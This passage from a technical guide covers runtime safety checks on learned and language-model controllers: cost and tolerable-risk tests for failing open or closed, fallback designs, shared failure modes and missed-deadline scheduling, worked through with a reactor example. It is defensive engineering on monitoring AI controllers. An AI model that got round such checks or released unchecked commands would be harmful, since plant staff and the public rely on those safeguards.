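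For a firewall, the trade-off can be reasonable, because one slow group of rules delays everyone's traffic and the other groups keep working. It would be a poor choice for the reactor. An older version of Snort, the inspection program in Cisco's firewalls, suspended slow rules for 60 seconds by default once an administrator had enabled the feature. If the reactor's controller suspended its pressure rule for that long, it would release 60 proposals without a pressure check, although the rule could probably have checked most of them in time. Setting Snort's suspension time to zero disabled a slow rule permanently, but an engineer might easily assume it prevented suspension.

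According to *Packet and intrusion rule latency threshold configuration*, Cisco's firewalls also have a narrower option, which stops inspecting a single packet that takes too long but leaves the rules active for the next one. This is closer to what failing open would mean for the reactor, where one overrun would release one command.

### The cost rule

A simple comparison of costs can help with the choice between refusing and releasing. Let p be the chance that an unchecked command is harmful, L the loss if it is, and C the cost of refusing it. Releasing the command then costs p × L on average, so on cost alone the controller should release it only if

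p × L < C.

C includes all the consequences of refusing the command, such as lost production and the risks of a restart. If refusing an emergency command could destroy the plant, C is enormous and the rule favours letting the command through. The rule also favours letting through the update to the operator's screen, because L is close to zero.

The reactor's valve commands are less clear-cut. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the proposals whose checks overrun is harmful, that a harmful one causes an average loss of $5 million, and that refusing a proposal means a shutdown costing $20,000. Releasing a proposal then costs an average of 1/1,000 × $5 million = $5,000, a quarter of the cost of refusing it. Over 315 overruns a year, releasing them all would cost about $1.6 million and refusing them all would cost $6.3 million. The two choices cost the same when p, the proportion of these proposals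 that are harmful, equals C / L, which here is $20,000 / $5 million, or 1 in 250.

The value of p must come from overruns only. It is tempting to use the share of harmful proposals among all proposals, because there is far more data on it. But unusual inputs may be both slow to check and dangerous. The fast temperature changes that slow down the reactor's simulations are also more likely to put the model in a situation that its training did not cover. The chance that a proposal is harmful, given that its check has overrun, is

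p = (share of harmful proposals whose checks overrun) × (share of all proposals that are harmful) / (share of all checks that overrun).

Suppose one proposal in a million is harmful. Even with that share fixed, p depends on how often checks on harmful proposals overrun. If harmful proposals took no longer to check than others, p would also be one in a million. If one in 100 checks on harmful proposals overruns, p is 0.01 × 0.000001 / 0.00001 = 1/1,000, the value used above. If half of them overrun, p rises to 1 in 20, and the average cost of releasing a command becomes $250,000, more than twelve times the cost of the shutdown.

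An engineer can estimate p by saving the inputs of every check that overruns and rerunning the check later without a time limit. If the rules are right, the share of reruns that refuse the command is a rough estimate of p. Past overruns are no longer a reliable guide to p if someone can choose the inputs, as the attacker on the firewall can, because that person can deliberately make harmful commands slow to check.

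### The tolerable-risk test

With p at 1 in 1,000, releasing the reactor's unchecked commands saves $4.7 million a year compared with shutting down. It also sends about 315 / 1,000 = 0.3 harmful commands a year to the valve, or one every three years. If the relief system that vents the vessel at high pressure fails once in 100 demands, overruns will cause about 0.003 vessel ruptures a year. That is about 30 times the limit if the company tolerates at most 0.0001 ruptures a year.

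The risk test has to come before the cost comparison. Lundteigen explains this with the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which divides risks into three regions. In the highest region, the activity is not allowed, whatever it would save. In the middle region, a company must reduce the risk further in proportion to how high it is, and a cost-benefit analysis can help it decide how much to spend. The lowest region contains risks comparable to those people accept in daily life. Under the assumed limit, releasing the reactor's commands falls in the highest region, so the $4.7 million is irrelevant.

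The designer could try to make the policy acceptable with a better relief system, which would have to fail no more than about once in 3,200 demands. That figure falls in level 3 of the four safety integrity levels that IEC 61508 uses to sort safety functions by how rarely they fail. According to Lundteigen, process plants mostly get by with levels 1 and 2 because they combine several layers of protection. The limit of 0.0001 also has to cover every other cause of a rupture, so overruns can use up only part of it.

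Better data could not soon show that the policy meets the limit either. With the existing relief system, p would have to be at most about 1 in 31,500. If an engineer reruns a year's 315 overdue checks and finds no harmful proposal, p could still be as high as about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because the upper bound after n harmless cases is roughly 3 / n. Demonstrating 1 in 31,500 would take about 94,500 overdue checks with no harmful proposal, or 300 years of operation.

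Refusal has to pass the same test. Suppose each shutdown and restart has a 1-in-10,000 chance of going wrong badly enough to need the relief system. With 315 shutdowns a year, the vessel ruptures

315 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 0.0003 times a year,

which is still three times the limit. Failing closed is ten times safer than releasing the commands here, but it isn't safe enough if every overrun shuts the reactor down. The designer needs fewer overruns or a gentler fallback.

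### A cheaper refusal

So far C has been the cost of a full shutdown, but the designer can change it by choosing a different fallback. Suppose the fallback opens the coolant valve fully and returns control to the model once its proposals pass the check again. The batch cools a little and takes slightly longer, which costs $50 in coolant and lost production. Releasing the command still costs $5,000 on average, so refusing it is a hundred times cheaper. Release would save money only if fewer than one in 100,000 of the unchecked proposals were harmful.

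| Response to an overrun | Average cost each time | Cost per year | Ruptures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the command | $5,000 | $1.6 million | 0.003 |
| Refuse it and shut down | $20,000 | $6.3 million | 0.0003 |
| Refuse it and open the coolant valve | $50 | $16,000 | Depends on the fallback |

The less disruptive fallback also gives operators less reason to disable the check. If the plant shut down nearly once a day, someone would soon find a way around the check. A minute of extra cooling each day might go unnoticed, though the log should still record it. Much of the apparent conflict between safety and production in this example came from assuming that refusing a command means stopping the plant. Before accepting an argument for failing open, an assessor should therefore check whether anyone has looked for a less disruptive fallback.

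### Different choices for different commands

A controller can respond to a timeout according to the risk of the proposed action. Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose such a policy in *The Alignment Flywheel*. An AI proposes an action, a separate "Safety Oracle" scores it, and an enforcement layer decides whether to carry it out. If the oracle takes too long, the enforcement layer refuses high-risk actions and creates a priority case for review. High-risk actions include irreversible operations, the use of privileged tools and high-impact physical actions. For lower-risk actions, the system may fail open, which means letting the action through, but it must log the event and escalate it. Repeated timeouts trigger a circuit breaker, which moves the whole system into a restricted mode.

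The policy is sensible, but there is little evidence yet on how well it works. Malomgré and Simoens describe their evaluation as a demonstration that the architecture can run. In one of its two scenarios, a simple stand-in for the oracle judged a fixed set of 15 replies to patients. At first the system escalated nine, and after two updates it allowed nine, blocked six and escalated none. The other scenario corrected errors in a learned spatial model and involved no live decisions. Malomgré and Simoens do not claim that the system is ready for clinical use or safe in production, and they list latency among the subjects needing further study.

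A practical difficulty is that the controller has to know the risk of a command before the check has finished. The type of command is often enough, as in this division for the reactor:

| Command | Response to an overrun | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start the next batch | Wait and raise an alarm | The vessel is empty and cold |
| Move the coolant valve during a reaction | Refuse and start the fallback | The reaction keeps producing heat |
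| Open the emergency cooling | Release | A delay is more dangerous than an unchecked command |
| Update the forecast on the operator's screen | Release and mark as unchecked | The controller does not use the forecast |

A command's type does not always determine its risk. Moving the valve from 40 to 35 per cent may be harmless in a cool vessel and dangerous in a hot one. If the designer wants to treat the two cases differently, the controller needs a temperature test that always finishes in time, and it must assume the higher risk if that test fails. The risk of a forecast update also changes if an engineer later connects the forecast to an automatic control loop. An unchecked update can then move a valve, although the table still lists it as harmless.

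Failing open on low-risk commands also prevents spurious trips, so a team under pressure may be tempted to reclassify a command as low-risk because it keeps stopping the plant. Each entry that permits release should therefore have its own estimates of p, L and C, and changing a command's class should require the same approval as changing the rules.

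## Designing the fallback

Refusing the 35 per cent proposal keeps it from reaching the valve, but the reaction continues to produce heat, so something else has to set the valve. The controller can cut power to the valve, hold the last approved position, follow a previously approved plan, switch to a simpler control program or call an operator. Any of these fallbacks has to start early enough to work.

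### The safe set and the recoverable set

A plant's safe set contains all the states that satisfy its safety limits. For the example reactor, these are the states below 110 °C, the temperature above which nothing can stop the reaction. The recoverable set contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the plant inside the safe set. It is smaller because the vessel keeps heating during the three seconds the coolant valve takes to open.

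In the coolant-pressure example, the contents heat up at 1.08 degrees per second at 90 °C and twice as fast for every ten degrees above that. At temperature T, the time left before 110 °C is therefore

t = 13.36 × (2^((90 − T)/10) − 0.25) seconds.

| Temperature when the fallback starts | Time left before 110 °C | Is the valve open in time? |
|---|---|---|
| 90 °C | 10.0 s | Yes |
| 95 °C | 6.1 s | Yes |
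| 100 °C | 3.3 s | Only just |
| 105 °C | 1.4 s | No |

The recoverable set ends at about 100.7 °C, where three seconds are left before the reaction runs away. At 105 °C the reactor is still in the safe set, but a fallback that starts then is too late, because the valve would not be fully open until 1.6 seconds after the runaway. If deposits slow the valve's opening to six seconds, the recoverable set ends at about 95 °C. The boundary also depends on the coolant pressure, the valve's position and the amount of unreacted material, so in a real plant it has several dimensions, and engineers usually have to estimate it.

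The worst drift during the total delay must therefore leave the system inside the recoverable set, a condition given in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a paper on mobile networks. In the reactor, up to two seconds pass between the drop in pressure and the first movement of the valve. The temperature rises from 90 to about 92.3 °C in that time, which leaves a margin of more than eight degrees. If the controller averages several readings to reduce noise, the average lags behind the true temperature, and this lag counts as part of the delay.

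The size of the recoverable set also depends on what the fallback is allowed to do. The third rule limits the model to steps of ten percentage points, one per second. Under the same limit, the fallback would take about eight seconds to fully open the valve from 20 per cent, which together with the two-second delay would use up all ten seconds. The fallback therefore needs permission, which the model lacks, to move the valve at full speed and over its whole range.

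In some states, no action the model is allowed to take is enough. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated plant, with a reactor and a distillation column, where language-model agents respond to faults. The agents cannot bypass the protective system, which has its own emergency cooling circuit. In four of the 20 fault scenarios, all involving a loss of cooling at the column's condenser, a later analysis tested the single actions open to the agents and found none that would have led to recovery. These are not runaway cases, because the simulated reaction absorbs heat. A combination of actions might have worked, but a fallback limited to the agents' own controls would have had little chance.

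### Removing power

The simplest fallback cuts the energy that holds the valve in position. A relay opens, the signal or air pressure disappears, and a spring moves the valve. No program has to run, so this works even if the controller and the gate at the valve have both stopped.

The unpowered state has to be safe. A robot arm holding a load needs brakes that engage without power, or the arm drops. A reactor needs a spring that opens the coolant valve, and the relay that cuts power must cut only the valve's supply. If it also stops the coolant pump, no coolant flows even with the valve fully open. The stirrer should keep running as well, because an unstirred vessel loses heat much more slowly.

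Removing power doesn't work if the mechanics fail, as at the batch reactor where a broken linkage kept a fail-open valve shut. Even when the valve works, removing power can only open it fully and keep it open, and an hour of full cooling may spoil the batch. If the plant adds one ingredient gradually, unreacted material can build up in the cold vessel and release its heat later, so the fallback has to stop the feed too. For the reactor, removing power is the right response when no working electronics are left to control the cooling more gently.

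### Holding the last approved command

The controller can also leave the valve at 40 per cent while it waits for a new approval. If the check finishes a moment late, the delay does not disrupt the plant. But the check has tested the 40 per cent setting only for as long as its simulation kept the valve there. The setting may no longer be suitable if the hold outlasts that period, or if something happens that the simulation left out, such as the drop in coolant pressure.

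*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) reports an experiment in which a controller regularly held its last command for too long. A language model set the power of two small laboratory heaters, one of them under a fan, to keep their average temperature at a target. The model chose each command to run for 30 seconds, but its next answer took 34 seconds on average and 73 at worst. Meanwhile, the heaters kept running at the old power, so the temperatures no longer matched the ones the model had started from. This often led to more retries and even longer delays. In a simulation that paused while the model worked, answers took 12.5 seconds on average. Little could go wrong with heaters of at most 0.3 watts, but delays that cause further delays would be unacceptable in a plant.

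A hold therefore needs the firm limit that expiring approvals give it at the valve, and the controller has to renew each approval in time. Malik (2026), in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, gives the example of a car whose current approval is valid for another 19 milliseconds, while a new one takes 20 to compute and verify. A program that knows only that the approval is valid now can't tell that it is already too late to renew it. Malik proves that a renewal will finish in time if, when it starts,

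remaining validity > renewal time + one sampling period.

The renewal time is a worst case that includes computation, communication, verification and the handover to the new command. The program checks the remaining validity once every sampling period. When only one period is left, it has to start the fallback immediately, because the approval may have expired by the next check. The extra period in the condition ensures that the new approval arrives before the fallback has to start.

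In the reactor, an approval lasts 1.5 seconds and the next check starts after one second, when 500 milliseconds remain. Suppose the gate reads the approval every 50 milliseconds. The capped check, including its messages, takes at most 440 milliseconds, and 440 + 50 = 490, so the condition holds with 10 milliseconds to spare. If the check runs in reserved slices of processor time, it can take 460 milliseconds, and the total of 510 is too long, so that version would need a lower cap on its simulation steps.

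Malik's program starts renewing one sampling period earlier still, because it may detect the falling validity up to one period late. The reactor's controller starts its checks at scheduled times, so it doesn't need this allowance.

Malik calculates the remaining validity from the distance to the safety limit and the fastest rate at which the system could approach it, much as in the formula for the time left before 110 °C. The engineer derives the formula in advance, so the running program only has to insert the latest measurements. Malik tested this in a simulation of one car following another. Two programs that considered only the distance between the cars and did not allow for delay started the fallback too late and violated the safety limit at every setting. Malik's program never violated it. A program that predicted the cars' movements as it ran was equally safe, but each evaluation took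 121 microseconds, compared with 2 for Malik's.

The simulation barely tested renewals, since Malik's program started none at most settings and at most eight at any one setting. The proof also assumes that the switch to the fallback is instantaneous and that the fallback can handle every state in which the switch may occur. The engineer has to verify the second assumption beforehand. For the reactor, this means that an approval must expire while the valve still has the three seconds it needs.

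Holding the valve at its last position works for the reactor for the half-second that the next check takes. It can't be the whole fallback, because a valve held at 40 per cent won't protect a vessel that needs full cooling.

### Following the last approved plan

A controller can avoid the weakness of a fixed hold by approving whole plans. Each plan consists of the next command and an ending that brings the system to a safe stop:

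```
every cycle:
    propose a new plan (next command + safe ending)
    check the whole plan, waiting at most L
    if it passed in time:
        store it in place of the old plan
    carry out the next step of the stored plan
```

If a check overruns, the system continues with the old plan and eventually reaches the end of it. The controller never has to plan an escape during an emergency, because it approved one in the previous cycle. The system therefore needs an approved plan before it starts, and each new plan must begin from the state the system will be in when the check finishes.

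*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek et al., 2020) applied this idea to driverless cars. Its method calculates all the places that other road users could legally reach. It approves a planned movement only if the car can then take a "fail-safe trajectory", a path to a safe state that avoids those places. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) developed the idea for learned controllers in general, with a predictive safety filter. At each step, the filter looks for the command closest to the proposed one that still leaves a backup plan leading into a known safe region. If it finds none, it uses the backup plan from the previous step.

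Blanco, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*, tested a similar arrangement on computing jobs, in a simulation of six chips that run neural networks. Some jobs have hard deadlines and others have soft ones. Before anything runs, the system calculates a timetable that meets every hard deadline even if each job takes its worst-case time. Every five milliseconds, a learned scheduler proposes a better timetable for the near future, and a fixed test checks whether all the hard-deadline jobs could still finish on time if the system followed it. If the proposal fails, the system follows the original timetable for that period and drops the soft-deadline jobs in the proposal.

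Without the test and the fallback, the learned scheduler met 99.8 per cent of the hard deadlines, which at one deadline per second would mean about 170 misses a day. With the fallback, it missed none. The safety layer had almost no effect on performance, since under heavy load the scheduler met 81.4 per cent of the soft deadlines with or without it. Blanco and colleagues also put the layer around older schedulers. Most of these missed many hard deadlines without it, but none missed any with it. The guarantee comes from a mathematical proof that holds however good or bad the scheduler is, provided the worst-case times are correct.

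Computing jobs are an easy case because little from outside can upset the timetable, but physical plans can become impossible halfway through. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics, describes robots that make up for slow models by carrying out an earlier sequence of actions while they compute the next one. The designer has to decide when new observations should replace the old sequence. In one of the survey's examples, a robot is supposed to wash a cup, but its gripper closes without securing the cup, so the remaining steps no longer make sense. A safe ending should therefore rely on as little as possible. For example, the robot can brake to a standstill whether or not it is holding the cup.

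For the reactor, a plan could be "35 per cent until the approval expires, then fully open". The simulation would test whether the vessel can still be saved if 35 per cent is the last command that gets through. This test may allow commands that the original temperature rule would block, because 35 per cent has to be safe for only 1.5 seconds instead of several minutes. But the simulation has to include the faults that could occur during those 1.5 seconds, such as the drop in coolant pressure, as well as the three seconds the valve takes to open.

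The reactor's fallback is always the same, so an engineer can build it into the gate permanently. A car needs a new fallback every cycle because the traffic changes, and its computer must store each one somewhere that will keep working if the planning program crashes.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The monitor in a Simplex architecture has to hand control to the simpler, verified controller while the plant is still in that controller's recoverable set. Engineers originally used the architecture in the 1990s to test new, complex controllers on equipment where a mistake could be dangerous.

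Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built such a system to balance a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. A neural network runs under Linux, and the simple controller and the monitor run under a small real-time operating system. A hypervisor, a program that divides a computer between operating systems, keeps the two apart on one chip. Linux has no direct access to the motor, so every command from the neural network has to pass through the real-time system.

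Every two milliseconds, the monitor combines the pendulum's angles and speeds into a single number, which is 0 when the pendulum is at rest upright and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. If the number reaches 1, the simple controller takes over until the number falls below 0.1. The monitor also checks whether the network's latest output is fresh, so an overrun can trigger the same switch as a dangerous state. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the simple controller brought it back.

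The slowest of 10,000 measured round trips to the network took 3.976 milliseconds, leaving 24 microseconds of the 4-millisecond period. That margin would be alarming if the pendulum depended on it, because a later run could easily be slower. With the monitor in place, a slower run should only cause an extra switch.

The monitor tests the present state, so one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the next test. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a strict guarantee would require testing the predicted next state, but they left this out because time and computing resources were short and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious. To look for errors in the estimate, they simulated states along its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent. They found no unrecoverable state inside the estimated set, though they note that sampling can't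 give an absolute guarantee.

They also tested the arrangement on a small rover in a laboratory corridor. The safe side limits the rover's speed near obstacles and stops it if it gets too close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within the 100-millisecond cycle of the LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. In another run, they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, and the rover still completed the course without a collision. The researchers demonstrated the arrangement on only two machines and reported no failure rates. Three of them have ties to Accelerat, which makes the hypervisor.

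The reactor's simple controller could be a single formula:

valve position = 40 + 12 × (T − 85) per cent, but never below 40 or above 100.

The valve is then 40 per cent open at 85 °C and fully open at 90 °C. The gate can calculate this in microseconds, without running a simulation that could overrun. The engineer still has to verify that the formula keeps the reactor in the safe set from every state in which the gate may switch.

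Opening the valve fully at every overrun wastes about $16,000 of cooling a year in this example, and the formula avoids most of that. The saving alone may not justify verifying another controller. The stronger reason to use the formula is that it can keep the batch at a useful temperature for hours if the check or the model stays out of service.

Unlike opening the valve fully, using the formula requires a working thermometer. If the reading freezes at 85 °C, the valve stays at 40 per cent however hot the vessel gets. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a component report when its output is unknown or degraded, so that the rest of the system can respond. If the thermometer did this, the gate could use the formula while the reading is good and open the valve fully when it isn't.

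### Handing over to a person

An operator may be able to handle a situation that no programmer foresaw, but needs time to notice the alarm, understand the problem, decide and act. Even at five seconds for each step, this takes 20 seconds, twice as long as the reactor has. Real cases can take much longer. At the batch reactor with the broken linkage, seven minutes were not enough. A fault that slows the check is also likely to set off other alarms at the same time, and Vyas and colleagues point out that many alarms in quick succession can overwhelm operators.

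In Vyas and Mercangöz's 2025 framework for language-model control, a model proposes an action, a simulation tests it, and a validator accepts it or sends it back with an explanation. After a set number of failed attempts, control is supposed to pass to a cautious fallback program or a human operator.

Neither of the two experiments in the study worked this way. In one, the model had to find a permitted route from a faulty state to normal operation on a diagram of the plant's states. After five rounds of correction, the program accepted the model's last route, even if it was invalid. On the largest diagrams, with 25 states, a small Llama model found a valid route in only 6 of 20 cases and averaged 37 seconds per case. In the heater experiment, after a fixed number of rounds, the program applied the best command available.

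This is harmless in a benchmark, but in a plant it would mean failing open after a delay. An assessor should therefore read the code that runs after the last attempt, because the design documents may describe a handover that the program lacks.

Handing the reactor over to an operator works only after another fallback has made the vessel safe. The operator then takes over a cool vessel with the valve open and has minutes to decide whether to continue the batch. Nesti and colleagues' rover also stops by itself first, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again.

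### Combining the designs in the reactor

The designs cover different failures, so the reactor can use all of them:

| Condition | What the valve does | Design |
|---|---|---|
| The next check is running and the old approval is valid | Stays at 40 per cent | Hold |
| The approval has run out and the temperature reading is good | Follows the formula | Simpler controller |
| The approval has run out and the reading is stale or implausible | Opens fully | Built-in safe ending |
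| The gate has stopped or lost power | Opens fully by spring | Removal of power |
| The fallback has controlled the vessel for a minute | Continues as before while an alarm calls the operator | Handover |

The gentler responses come first, but they must leave enough time for the harsher ones. If coolant pressure dropped and the gate used the formula for eight seconds before detecting a bad reading, only two of the ten seconds would be left, but the valve needs three. The gate should therefore check the reading each time it uses the formula.

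The *OperAItor* simulation offers some evidence for trying a gentle response before a harsh one. Vyas and Mercangöz had language-model agents try to correct each fault before the protective system stopped the plant. The system stopped the plant in 18 of the 20 scenarios when there were no agents. When agents were added and their commands were checked, that number fell to between 5 and 8 for three of the four language models.

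Results for the fourth and smallest model depended heavily on the kind of check. Its commands led to 13 stops with no check, 7 with fixed rules, and 15 when another language model checked them. A poor check can cause more shutdowns than no check. The protective system could still stop the plant in each case.

### Failures that the check and the fallback share

A fallback is useless if the fault that delays the check also disables the fallback. Suppose the reactor has 315 overruns a year and its fallback fails once in 1,000 demands. If overruns and fallback failures are independent, the reactor is left without protection about 0.3 times a year. If one overrun in 100 comes from a processor fault that also stops the fallback, this adds about three cases a year, ten times as many as independent failures cause. Making the fallback program more reliable would barely change the total.

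| Shared part | What can go wrong | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | A crash stops the check and the simple controller | Run the simple controller in the gate |
| Thermometer | A frozen reading misleads both | Add a second sensor, preferably of another type |
| Clock | A slow clock delays both the time limit and the expiry of approvals | Give the gate its own clock |
| Power supply | Both lose power | Use a valve that opens by spring |
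| Reactor model | The same error affects the check and the design of the fallback | Test the fallback's limits on the real plant |
| Coolant valve | A stuck valve obeys neither | Install a separate emergency cooling line |

The hypervisor in Nesti and colleagues' system separates the software well, so a crash under Linux should not stop the simple controller, which has its own processor core and memory. But both sides depend on one chip, so a hardware fault could stop them together. On the rover, the neural network and the safe side also use distances from the same LiDAR. If the LiDAR overestimates the distance to a wall, the network may keep the rover moving, and the safe side won't stop it. Nesti and colleagues did not study sensor faults, though they advise adding a module to detect them.

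An error in the reactor model is harder to notice because it causes no visible failure. If the simulation underestimates how fast the reaction heats up, it approves dangerous commands. If the engineer also used it to calculate the recoverable set, the fallback will start too late. The *OperAItor* results can't reveal this problem because the model that checked the agents' commands matched the simulated plant exactly. In a real plant, the engineer should compare the predicted heating rate with measurements and allow for the difference when choosing the boundary of the recoverable set.

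The coolant supply is the hardest part to duplicate. Every response in the reactor's table opens the same valve on the same pipe. If the valve sticks or the pipe loses all its pressure, the reactor needs a backup that depends on neither, such as the relief system or an emergency cooling line with its own supply. The backup should also be triggered by its own sensor and act without waiting for the safety controller.

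## Repeated overruns and the return to normal operation

When one check is late, the model loses control of the reactor for about a second, and the gate uses the fallback during that time. But the next check starts half a second after the limit expires, with the reactor in nearly the same state, so it may well overrun too. The designer has to decide what to do with a check that is still running and how many overruns the process can tolerate. The designer also needs separate rules for returning to normal operation, because a model that regains control too early may lose it again within seconds.

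### What to do with the late check

*Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways to treat a control job that has missed its deadline. The computer can abort the job and start the next one on time, let it finish and skip the next one, or let it finish and queue the next one behind it.

Suppose a check starts at time zero and needs 1.3 seconds, and the following check, due at 1.0 seconds, needs only 0.3:

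| Late check | Next check starts | Next answer arrives | Time limit for that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aborted at 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.3 s | 1.5 s |
| Finishes, next one skipped | 2.0 s | 2.3 s | 2.5 s |
| Finishes, next one queued | 1.3 s | 1.6 s | 1.5 s |

Queueing turns one slow check into two overruns, even though the second check was quick. Aborting gives the earliest answer but takes some work to build. *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems* (Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer, 2026) points out that common operating systems do not abort late jobs by themselves, so the engineer has to add time checks and a reset to the program. An aborted program may also leave half-updated data behind. The reactor's simulations avoid this problem because each one starts from fresh measurements. A check that kept a running estimate of the unreacted material would have to restore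 the old estimate before running again.

An ordinary control program can still make some use of a late result, but the reactor's gate can't, so a late approval should only be logged.

ABB controllers offer the choice as a setting called "Missed cycle behavior". The default, "Next", skips the missed cycle, while "ASAP" starts the task again as soon as possible. In one example, an urgent task needs 12 milliseconds but should run every 10, and a less urgent task needs 6 milliseconds every 30. With "ASAP", the urgent task takes all the processor time, so the other task can't start and its watchdog trips. With "Next", the urgent task runs late without an alarm, but the other task still runs, at intervals of 20 or 40 milliseconds. If the less urgent task contained the reactor's emergency cooling, "ASAP" would disable the cooling.

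### Zeroing or holding the output

The actuator still needs a signal while the check is late, and the controller usually either sets it to zero or holds its last value. According to Maggio and colleagues, zero suits a robot following a path, since a robot on course needs no correction. Holding the last value suits a helicopter keeping its altitude in a steady wind, because the wind will probably still be blowing in the next cycle.

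A much simplified reactor shows how the choice depends on the number of misses. Let x be the number of degrees above the target of 85 °C, and u the correction from changing the coolant flow:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), with u(k) = −0.7x(k) when the check finishes.

Without a correction, the deviation grows by a fifth in each cycle. With one, it halves. "Zero" here means no correction, so the valve stays at its ordinary position. It does not mean a zero signal, which could shut the valve. After one success and a run of misses, the deviation is this multiple of its starting value:

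| Misses in a row | Zero | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.72 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 0.864 | −1.684 |
| 4 | 1.037 | −2.721 |

Holding is better than zeroing for a single miss but worse for two or more, because the reactor keeps receiving a correction for a deviation that has already gone and overshoots in the other direction. If the pattern of one success and three misses repeats, holding multiplies the deviation by 1.684 each time, so the temperature swings grow wider. Zeroing becomes unstable only at four misses, and the deviation then grows slowly.

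In this example, any mixture of shorter runs of misses is also stable, because the controller calculates a new correction from a single number at each success. Real plants have several linked variables, and Maggio and colleagues found systems that were stable when a run of n misses followed by a success repeated, but unstable when runs of different lengths up to n alternated. They therefore calculate the joint spectral radius, which measures the fastest long-term growth that any permitted sequence can cause. If it is below 1, the system is stable under every permitted sequence. The exact value usually cannot be calculated, but upper and lower bounds on it are often close together.

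They applied the method to an invented system that runs away without control, as a Segway would, and to a motor for electric steering, which settles by itself. These are the longest runs of misses for which they could guarantee stability:

| Output and late job | Runaway system | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, abort | 1 | Any number |
| Zero, skip next | 1 | 17 |
| Zero, queue | 1 | 1 |
| Hold, abort | 5 | 2 |
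| Hold, skip next | 2 | 1 |
| Hold, queue | 0 | 0 |

No general rule follows for choosing between zeroing and holding, so each plant needs its own calculation. Queueing never did better than the alternatives here, though Seidel and colleagues cite a more recent experiment in which it helped. They leave queueing out of their own work because it makes guarantees harder to prove.

Stability is also too weak a test for safety, since it only means that the deviation eventually dies out. Cervin and Maggio make this argument for systems with bursts of missed deadlines, where the size of the disturbance and the recovery also matter. If the simplified reactor starts 4 degrees below its target and the controller holds the correction through three misses, the temperature rises to 6.7 degrees above the target. That is 91.7 °C, above the 90 °C allowed by the rules, even if every later check finishes on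 time.

The gate on the full reactor is stricter. It starts the fallback at the first overrun because it must allow for the drop in coolant pressure, which the simplified equation leaves out.

### Limits on misses in a window

A limit on the average rate of missed deadlines gives little protection, because a rate of 10 per cent can mean a miss every tenth cycle or a hundred consecutive misses in a thousand cycles. *Weakly hard real-time systems* (Bernat, Burns and Liamosi, 2001) introduced a more precise kind of limit for systems that can tolerate some missed deadlines. The most common form of weakly hard constraint allows at most m misses in any K consecutive cycles. Other forms limit only consecutive misses, or require a minimum number of met deadlines in each window.

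Suppose the simplified reactor holds its output and may miss at most three cycles in any ten. Three misses in a row then leave at least seven successes in the window. One success and three misses multiply the deviation by 1.684, and six more successes multiply it by 0.5⁶, so a full round leaves

1.684 × 0.5⁶ = 0.026

of the original deviation. The same run of three misses that made the reactor unstable is now survivable, because the window guarantees time to recover. The brief swing to 1.684 remains.

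The notation (m, k) is used in two ways. It can mean that at least m deadlines are met in k cycles or that at most m are missed, so "(2, 10)" can permit eight misses or two. *REPOSE* (2026), a paper on fitting security tasks into real-time schedules, defines m as the number of deadlines met, but then describes a system that tolerates no misses as having m = 0, which is correct only if m counts misses. A specification should therefore state the limit in words.

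Engineers usually design a controller for perfect timing and then test how many missed deadlines it tolerates, but Seidel and colleagues included the expected misses in the design. They tested their controllers on a pendulum that a motor balances upright, with 100 runs of about two minutes for each controller and setting. In one setting, the controller could miss up to three of any five deadlines, and the motor held its last command after each miss. A standard controller kept the pendulum near the top for 23 per cent of the time when each permitted miss occurred with a probability of one half. The controllers designed for misses, one of which corrects more strongly after each further miss, kept it there for at least 99 per cent of the time.

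The standard controller did better, at 52 per cent, when every permitted miss occurred. A test with the maximum number of misses can therefore fail to reveal a more harmful irregular pattern. The special design made little difference under gentler conditions. With zeroed output and a miss probability of one half, all the controllers kept the system upright 96 to 98 per cent of the time, even though they could miss seven deadlines in ten.

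*Guaranteed on-line weakly-hard real-time systems* (Bernat and Cayssials, 2001) proposes a scheduler that enforces limits on missed deadlines. It normally runs tasks in any convenient order, but switches to a "panic mode" when necessary to stay within the limits. If a check may miss two cycles in ten and has just missed two, the scheduler must make sure the check finishes in the next cycle, even if this delays other work.

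### Taking time from less important tasks

In mixed-criticality scheduling, the designer decides in advance which tasks lose processor time when there isn't enough for all of them. Suppose the reactor's processor spends 200 milliseconds of every second on communication, 500 on the operator's forecast and usually no more than 120 on the check, for a total of up to 820. The cap on simulation steps allows the check 320 milliseconds, which would raise the total to 1,020, more than the second available. The designer could buy a faster processor, or let the check take time from the forecast on the rare occasions when it needs more than 120 milliseconds.

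The idea goes back to Vestal's *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (2007). Vestal gave each task several worst-case execution times, from the slowest run in ordinary tests to a far more cautious bound. To show that an important task meets its deadline, the engineer uses the cautious figures for every task that could delay it, while the ordinary figures are enough for an unimportant task. In data from three aircraft systems, the reserved times were on average 21, 72 and 34 per cent above the slowest measured runs. Together with changes to how some tasks were scheduled, the method made room for 11, 42 and 59 per cent more work than the traditional analysis allowed. Vestal had to guess some of the figures and calls the results suggestive but not conclusive.

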